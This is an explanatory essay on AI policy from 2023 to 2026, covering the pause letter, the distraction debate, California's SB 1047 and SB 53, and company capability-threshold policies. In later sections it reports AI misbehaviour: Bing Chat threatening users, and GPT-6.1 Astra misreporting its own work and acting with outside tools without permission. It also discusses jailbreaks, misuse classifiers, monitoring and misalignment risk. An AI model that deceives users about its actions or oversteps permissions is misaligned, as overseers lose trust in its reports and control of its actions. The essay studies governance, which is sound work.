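In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who later modelled the case for adopting AI gradually.

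The letter's first source for its claim that AI posed profound risks was a 2021 paper on large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, a research group that Timnit Gebru founded. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the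 people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border checks, to have a say.

The two groups agreed on more than their tone suggests. The letter's signatories had also asked for watermarking, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. But they started from the premise that capabilities were rising too fast for existing institutions to cope, and concluded that the labs had to stop. Gebru and colleagues held that harm came from companies' choices, which regulation could control whatever the systems were capable of. They also called the prospect of such powerful systems "imaginary", a prediction that now looks wrong, though their demands for disclosure and accountability did not depend on it.

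Others soon repeated the charge of distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee took a similar view, though it also accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. That article also reports an objection from the global South that fear of extinction attracts investment to rich countries' technology industries while poorer countries bear the costs. Some critics thought talk of extinction served the technology companies. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also warned in November 2023 that speculation could crowd out nearer problems, so not all the companies saw their interests that way.

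### Three experiments on distraction

For about a year, people argued, mostly without evidence, over whether talk of existential risk distracted from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, then tested the claim on 10,800 people.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with the same four-group design. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate risks such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

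The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a paid survey platform. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might confuse a harm's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

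Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines would also have lowered people's ratings of *immediate* risks, and the effects in this table should be negative.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
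|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
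| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses at once makes flukes more common. Only one of the seven effects is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the effect did not reappear in the third, larger experiment. In that experiment, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the impact of the two about equally.

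A few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. Participants read the headlines only once, so the result is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and it is almost no evidence about legislatures. A survey respondent can raise the score for every risk, but a committee has limited time and must choose which subjects to discuss. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public debate should not be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, advises readers to presume that claims of distraction are false. That presumption may be fair for public opinion, but applying it to parliamentary agendas would require other evidence.

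### Money, searches and legislative time

Organisations that work on identified harms continued to receive funding. In August 2023, at the end of a summer of headlines about human extinction from AI, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to DAIR. Both grants paid more per year than the foundation's earlier grants to the same groups. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

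Google searches showed no clear diversion of interest either. After controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other related topics showed almost no association. This is weak evidence, because other events could have affected the searches, but a large diversion would probably have shown up.

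Governments' agendas were more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of powerful models. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The British organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better places to handle the other harms, which is reasonable only if those processes do handle them.

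The most direct test came in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk after signing more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the previous 30 days. The legislature had passed both kinds of bill in the same session. Nobody can tell whether it would have passed more bills on deepfakes or workplace software without the long fight over the vetoed one.

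Canadian MPs took up the same choice at a hearing on 26 January 2026 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence, Number 024*, 2026). Michael Barrett, a Conservative, said that whatever catastrophes might be possible, Parliament might first have to address sexual deepfakes of children and chatbots that counsel suicide. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, which campaigns to ban superintelligent AI, answered that "I do not believe it should be one or the other". Miotti's example was Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which had recently produced sexualised images of real people. Grok also writes code and makes plans, and according to Miotti its developers do not fully understand or control it. On this account the deepfakes and the feared loss of control have the same underlying cause, so lawmakers can use existing law and liability against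 deepfakes while prohibiting superintelligence to prevent a loss of control. The chair cut Miotti off partway through the point about liability because time had run out.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed about the common cause and blamed competition between companies. Earlier that afternoon, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, had told the MPs that present harms need attention but would not by themselves justify mobilising the whole government. He said officials should stop reacting to "yesterday's AI".

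Whether the two concerns compete depends mostly on the remedy. Testing before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers can expose both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that helps with hacking. Other remedies address only one concern, such as a treaty against superintelligence or a rule that platforms must take down deepfakes within hours. Lawmakers can avoid much of the conflict by starting with measures that address both, but they eventually have to rank the rest.

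### The veto of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 shifted the argument from which harms deserved attention to what proof regulation required. As Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, the bill aimed to stop people from using the largest models to cause "critical harms", such as major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds that it would have covered modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), be able to shut down any model they controlled. They could have faced liability if they failed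 to meet these requirements.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two kinds of reason for the veto, the first about the bill's design. He described the central question as whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by the actual risks of a system, which is the old choice between regulating models and regulating uses. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It would also put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

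Newsom's second reason was that he would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Several Californian members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. He still agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

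The objection about design has some force, but the bill was more adaptable than the veto message suggests, since it would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold every year from 2027. The objection about evidence is harder to assess because the message did not specify what findings would have been enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that most of the bill's safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. A state arguably needs less evidence to require those steps than to ban a product.

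### A high standard of evidence

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, most of them at American universities, published a statement on the same problem, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses, and warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good. As an example, they said that no solid evidence supported the specific compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act or President Biden's executive order.

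They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk an AI model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as internet search engines. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 in 100 people who try to write working malware succeed with a search engine, and 6 in 100 succeed with a search engine and a model. The model's marginal risk is two more successes per 100 people, and lawmakers who attribute all six to the model will overestimate what restricting it could achieve. The comparison also helps officials choose where to act. If most of the danger exists without AI, better computer security may do more good than rules for models.

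Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which changes over time. If each new model is compared with the one before it, every increase in risk can look small even as the total grows large. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022, avoids this problem but becomes artificial once nobody works without AI. A marginal-risk finding also covers only the models available when it was made, and newer models may or may not change it. A law or policy that relies on such a finding therefore needs to set a date for repeating the measurement.

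Bommasani and colleagues favoured transparency requirements, early-warning tests, reports of misuse, and perhaps a registry of capable models, rather than passive waiting. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a documented harm, to responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make cyberattacks much easier might still agree on what to do if it does.

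Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, is more sceptical of forecasts in *AI Snake Oil*, his 2024 book with Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the probability of disaster from human-level AI cannot be meaningfully estimated because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate, and that governments should not base drastic measures on such numbers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of surprises. A request for a persuasive email may be for marketing or phishing, and the model has no way to distinguish them, so they would put much of the defence downstream, such as in email filters. They fear that limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

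Resilience is attractive because it is useful under many forecasts, including wrong ones. Stronger computer security, for example, helps whether the attacker is a teenager or an AI agent. Because resilience relies on recovery, it helps least against sudden, permanent harm, which is the kind critics of the essay expect. The dispute therefore returns to how fast capabilities will grow, a question Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped policymakers would not need to settle.

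### Biased evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the most detailed criticism of the demand for evidence. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is a skewed sample, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some risks.

Companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits. Tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite research which found that many harmlessness benchmarks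 mostly measured how capable a model was.

A third bias is to underweight harms that have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record made warnings easier to discount. Past successes are weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, and even weaker if the system keeps changing, as AI models do between versions.

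Casper and colleagues also distrust the people who produce the evidence. AI researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, and may overlook, for instance, how a system treats caste in India. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. The statement's website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. To show how familiar the call for more evidence is, the paper prints three unlabelled quotations and asks readers to guess the subject. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 article against action on climate change, and the letter that Lofgren and others wrote about SB 1047.

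A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but does not refute it. The comparison with tobacco also has limits. By 1965, the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking kills. But for an AI disaster without precedent, the decisive evidence may not exist anywhere, even in a company's files. The comparison therefore supports making companies disclose what they know more than it supports banning their products.

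People who otherwise disagree about AI share a distrust of industry research. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who want policy to concentrate on present harms, complained in Scientific American in 2023 that too much AI research came from corporate labs or academics with industry funding, and that much of it was irreproducible hype. They thought this research exaggerated what AI could do, whereas Casper and colleagues fear that industry research understates the risks.

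A high standard of proof can block action on AI bias, which is hard to measure, as easily as action on extinction risk. This gives supporters of present-harms policy another reason to care how high the standard is. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford technology centre, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there had not been "massive evidence" of it.

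### Fifteen duties to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They write that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

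They propose 15 objectives that do not depend on which risks turn out to be real:

- **Institutions and registration:** governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would register frontier systems.
- **Documents:** developers would record each system's intended behaviour and basic facts, their internal risk assessments, an independent assessment, plans to reduce risks, reports on use after release, security measures, computing resources, and any procedures for shutting the system down.
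- **Scrutiny:** the public would see redacted versions of these documents and regulators full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's with those of its competitors.
- **Signals from outside:** developers would label AI-made content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

Most of this is paperwork by design. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. In *Grimshaw v Ford*, a case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire after a collision, internal documents helped the victims win. A cautious company therefore learns to leave no record of risks unless the law requires one. When the law does require one and outsiders can read it, a company with poor documents looks worse than its rivals.

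In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 objectives. The EU fully met nine and partly met five. The UK met one, by having an AI Security Institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers.

Critics say that such duties would burden developers and lead step by step to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to meet the most demanding of these duties voluntarily. They add that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended.

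### The cost of a wrong early rule

That answer leaves one difficulty open, because a process rule also has premises. Somebody must decide which developers have to keep records, and in 2025 that usually meant a compute or cost threshold. Casper and colleagues admit that these are poor proxies for risk, but think the worst result is that a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. They don't consider the opposite error, in which a threshold leaves out the developer whose records matter most. Officials who receive a steady flow of reports from everyone else may then feel better informed than they are, which is the "false sense of security" Newsom warned about. A threshold set at 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would also have begun to go out of date within months, as inference compute became more important.

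A mistaken substantive rule does more harm, because it can keep a useful product off the market. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay such a rule, and the duties that Casper and colleagues propose would help ensure that the delay produces information.

The two camps were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had reserved their high standard for highly committal laws, and Casper and colleagues accepted that uncertainty can justify delaying substantive ones. Both wanted transparency and incident reports, but they disagreed about whether governments should require them immediately and about what counts as committal. SB 1047 combined procedural and substantive requirements. Its published safety plans were procedural, but it would also have required developers to be able to carry out a shutdown, whereas Casper and colleagues would have required them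 only to document any shutdown procedure.

Neither camp solved the problem of unprecedented harms. Incident reports cover only harms that have already happened. Tests can find warning signs, such as a model that gives useful help with a pathogen, but even with more documentation, a government still has to decide how strong a sign justifies a restriction.

### Where the sides met

Casper and colleagues thanked two signatories of the 2024 statement, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussing their paper with them. Over the following months, the positions converged. In July 2025 all 17 signatories, with three more colleagues, acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to delay regulation. They now recommended using policy to produce evidence faster, through testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release,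 and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They still emphasized marginal risk, and they listed their industry roles.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. Evidence-seeking duties ease the dilemma by shortening the wait, but they cannot remove it if capabilities change faster than researchers can complete and publish studies.

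In California, Newsom had requested expert advice when he issued the veto. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, appeared in June 2025. It rejected the idea that only observed harms count as evidence. Because the science of testing AI is immature, it argued, policymakers should also use modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. It recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. Like Collingridge, it warned that early choices can become hard to undo. It advised lawmakers to provide for updating numerical thresholds and, if necessary, changing what they measure.

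Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and for SB 53 he dropped the parts of SB 1047 that went furthest beyond disclosure.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
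| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty, but large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The Legislature, after a department's recommendation |

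Adler told the Canadian committee that the new law was a good start but needed to go much further. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Adler put OpenAI's value at around $800 billion.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must assess recent evidence and developments, then recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to keep them in line with technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. It must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also consider how early a developer could tell whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

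The clause covers the premise most likely to fail first, that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP identifies the most advanced models. The department could advise replacing training compute with another measure, as the expert report suggested. Starting in 2027, state officials must also publish yearly summaries of the incident reports, so the Legislature should receive new evidence along with the advice. That never happened under most of the review schemes that McCray and colleagues surveyed.

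But the department can only recommend changes, and the old definitions stay in force until the Legislature amends them. SB 53 sets no deadline for a vote. The bill that Newsom rejected, partly for lacking adaptability, would have let an agency change the compute threshold on its own. The department's annual duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also does not require anyone to ask whether publishing safety plans is still enough.

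## 2023 to 2026: company rules triggered by capability thresholds

The safety plans that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow began as voluntary company policies. Most name an ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguard such a model would need, and commit the company to holding the model back until the safeguard is ready. The company thus decides in advance when it will reopen its decision to keep building and selling models.

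### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its graded safety levels were modeled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a search engine or a textbook, or showed a low-level ability to act on its own. It would then need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training.

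OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that scored critical even then.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

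Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its usual name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, as they can on the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. But the commitment works only if the company can tell when a model has reached the threshold and then keeps its promise.

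### One threshold from definition to publication

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a capability threshold for help with weapons. A model would need the ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

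Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it with question sets, expert probing and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. None of these tests could show directly whether a novice would succeed in building such a weapon. Anthropic therefore could neither establish nor rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution. This put the burden of proof on the company, much as an aviation approval lapses when nobody can show that it still holds.

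Anthropic had described the planned safeguards seven months earlier. It would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, and use AI filters called classifiers to screen prompts and answers as they appeared. It would also use slower monitoring to detect misuse that the filters missed, and would find and patch "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round these protections. To make theft harder, Anthropic would require more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

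Anthropic announced the decision on the day it released Opus 4, along with its test results and an account of the safeguards. But safeguards can fail after a company announces them. A blog post on the company's next round of disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had earlier missed in a chemical and biological classifier. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities but doesn't test its safeguards can miss such a failure.

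### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has revised its policy many times. These are the changes that matter most for whether a threshold can force the company to act.

| Change | Earlier promise | Later promise | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test every three months | Test every six months | Rushed tests were less good |
| October 2024 | Design tests with a sixfold safety buffer | Rely on observation and rough predictions | Its methods could not predict so far ahead with confidence |
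| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | None in its public log, which calls the change minor |
| February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Publish risk reports and safety goals, with no promise to stop unilaterally | It needed flexibility, and some safeguards were beyond any one company |

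The 2024 changes came mostly from experience. After a year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The tests were also supposed to include a buffer, so that they gave warning well before a model became dangerous, even if the next model used several times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Anthropic learned that it could not calculate this buffer. It judged the danger small while capabilities improved smoothly, but wrote that it might later need quantitative predictions.

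The May 2025 change looks different. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May and eight days later announced that Opus 4 would be subject to it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a safety policy should not work by weakening its requirements at the last minute. Anthropic may have learned while preparing its defences that it could not stop a skilled insider. That would be new knowledge about the safeguard, but stealing the model would be no less dangerous.

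The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, is harder to judge. Anthropic had another threshold, for automating AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

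Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often left it unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do by itself, and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

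Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, later counted the rewrite among the company's failures because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the answer from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and summarises his defence of the rewrite as a need for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively at the frontier, and that it would leave the frontier if it stopped alone.

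The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not follow. They welcome the new risk reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. They also worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

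Anthropic had learned that its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it had faced the same uncertainty with Opus 4 and responded by applying the safeguards. Uncertainty about tests is a reason to act before a threshold is reached, and does not by itself explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. The reasons for that change were competition and the cost of the safeguards, which became pressing because the higher thresholds were close.

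Later revisions were smaller. In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research referred to AI doubling the rate of progress in capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is probably harder, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computing time. Anthropic also wrote that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it did not commit to doing so. Another update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a role in the company's governance, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

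### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, tracks three categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the top two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a risk category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company would stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle them through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old Critical level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone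 to act against their own interests, and it is hard to see why that would not be severe.

OpenAI seems to have dropped persuasion from the framework because of a decision about which harms the framework was for. It did not cite any discovery that persuasive models were safer than it had thought, and there is little sign that it was avoiding a threshold it was about to reach. Persuasion had been the only category in which GPT-4o scored medium in 2024, but no model had reached high. The change still removed the trigger that would have made OpenAI reconsider if models became sharply more persuasive.

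*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit the exemption, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. After Anthropic's rewrite a year later, two leading developers had made some of their promises depend on each other's conduct, so a lapse by one could loosen the rules at both.

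Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure clearer and praised the framework for covering misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) inside the company. But it criticized the framework for not specifying how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, which left little to hold the company to.

The two companies now also write separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Calvin accused Anthropic of being the first to write a weaker plan of this kind, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A law that requires companies to follow their published plans gives company lawyers a reason to put less in those plans.

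### The threshold decisions of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the tests took place over the few days before the announcement, and the company reached its conclusion the night before.

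The framework worked much as its drafters intended, with a test before release and a quick public warning. Cotra (2026) recounts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The slowdowns came after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, so the thresholds were not the only cause.

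OpenAI then cancelled a release for a reason that its capability thresholds did not cover. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and could finish difficult tasks with less human help than earlier models. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was more often dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

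The 2025 framework's three tracked categories sort models mainly by capability, so they cover neither of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which concerned how the model tended to behave. The case shows that a company can give up a launch at some loss to itself, but OpenAI applied its own alignment standards, and outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

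Anthropic's biology decisions followed the if-then form more closely. It has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons, which could be worse than any that exist. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the model's system card, published in September. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

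Anthropic had revised that higher threshold in May, saying the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. Anthropic may well be right, but anyone comparing the November finding with earlier ones has to check whether the model, the test or the definition has changed.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests like these would catch a step change in advance. A test can give early warning only if weaker models show some of the dangerous ability first. If a model that fails at one stage of making a weapon is followed by one that succeeds at every stage, the last result before the jump will look reassuring. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was meant to address this problem, but the company loosened it because it could not make the predictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among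 its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### METR's review, and why its conclusion expires

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

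Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, its monitoring of models also seemed weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

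The reason matters because it determines how long the conclusion lasts. Suppose that *c* is the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, *m* the chance that an able model would try, and *s* the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

risk = c × m × s

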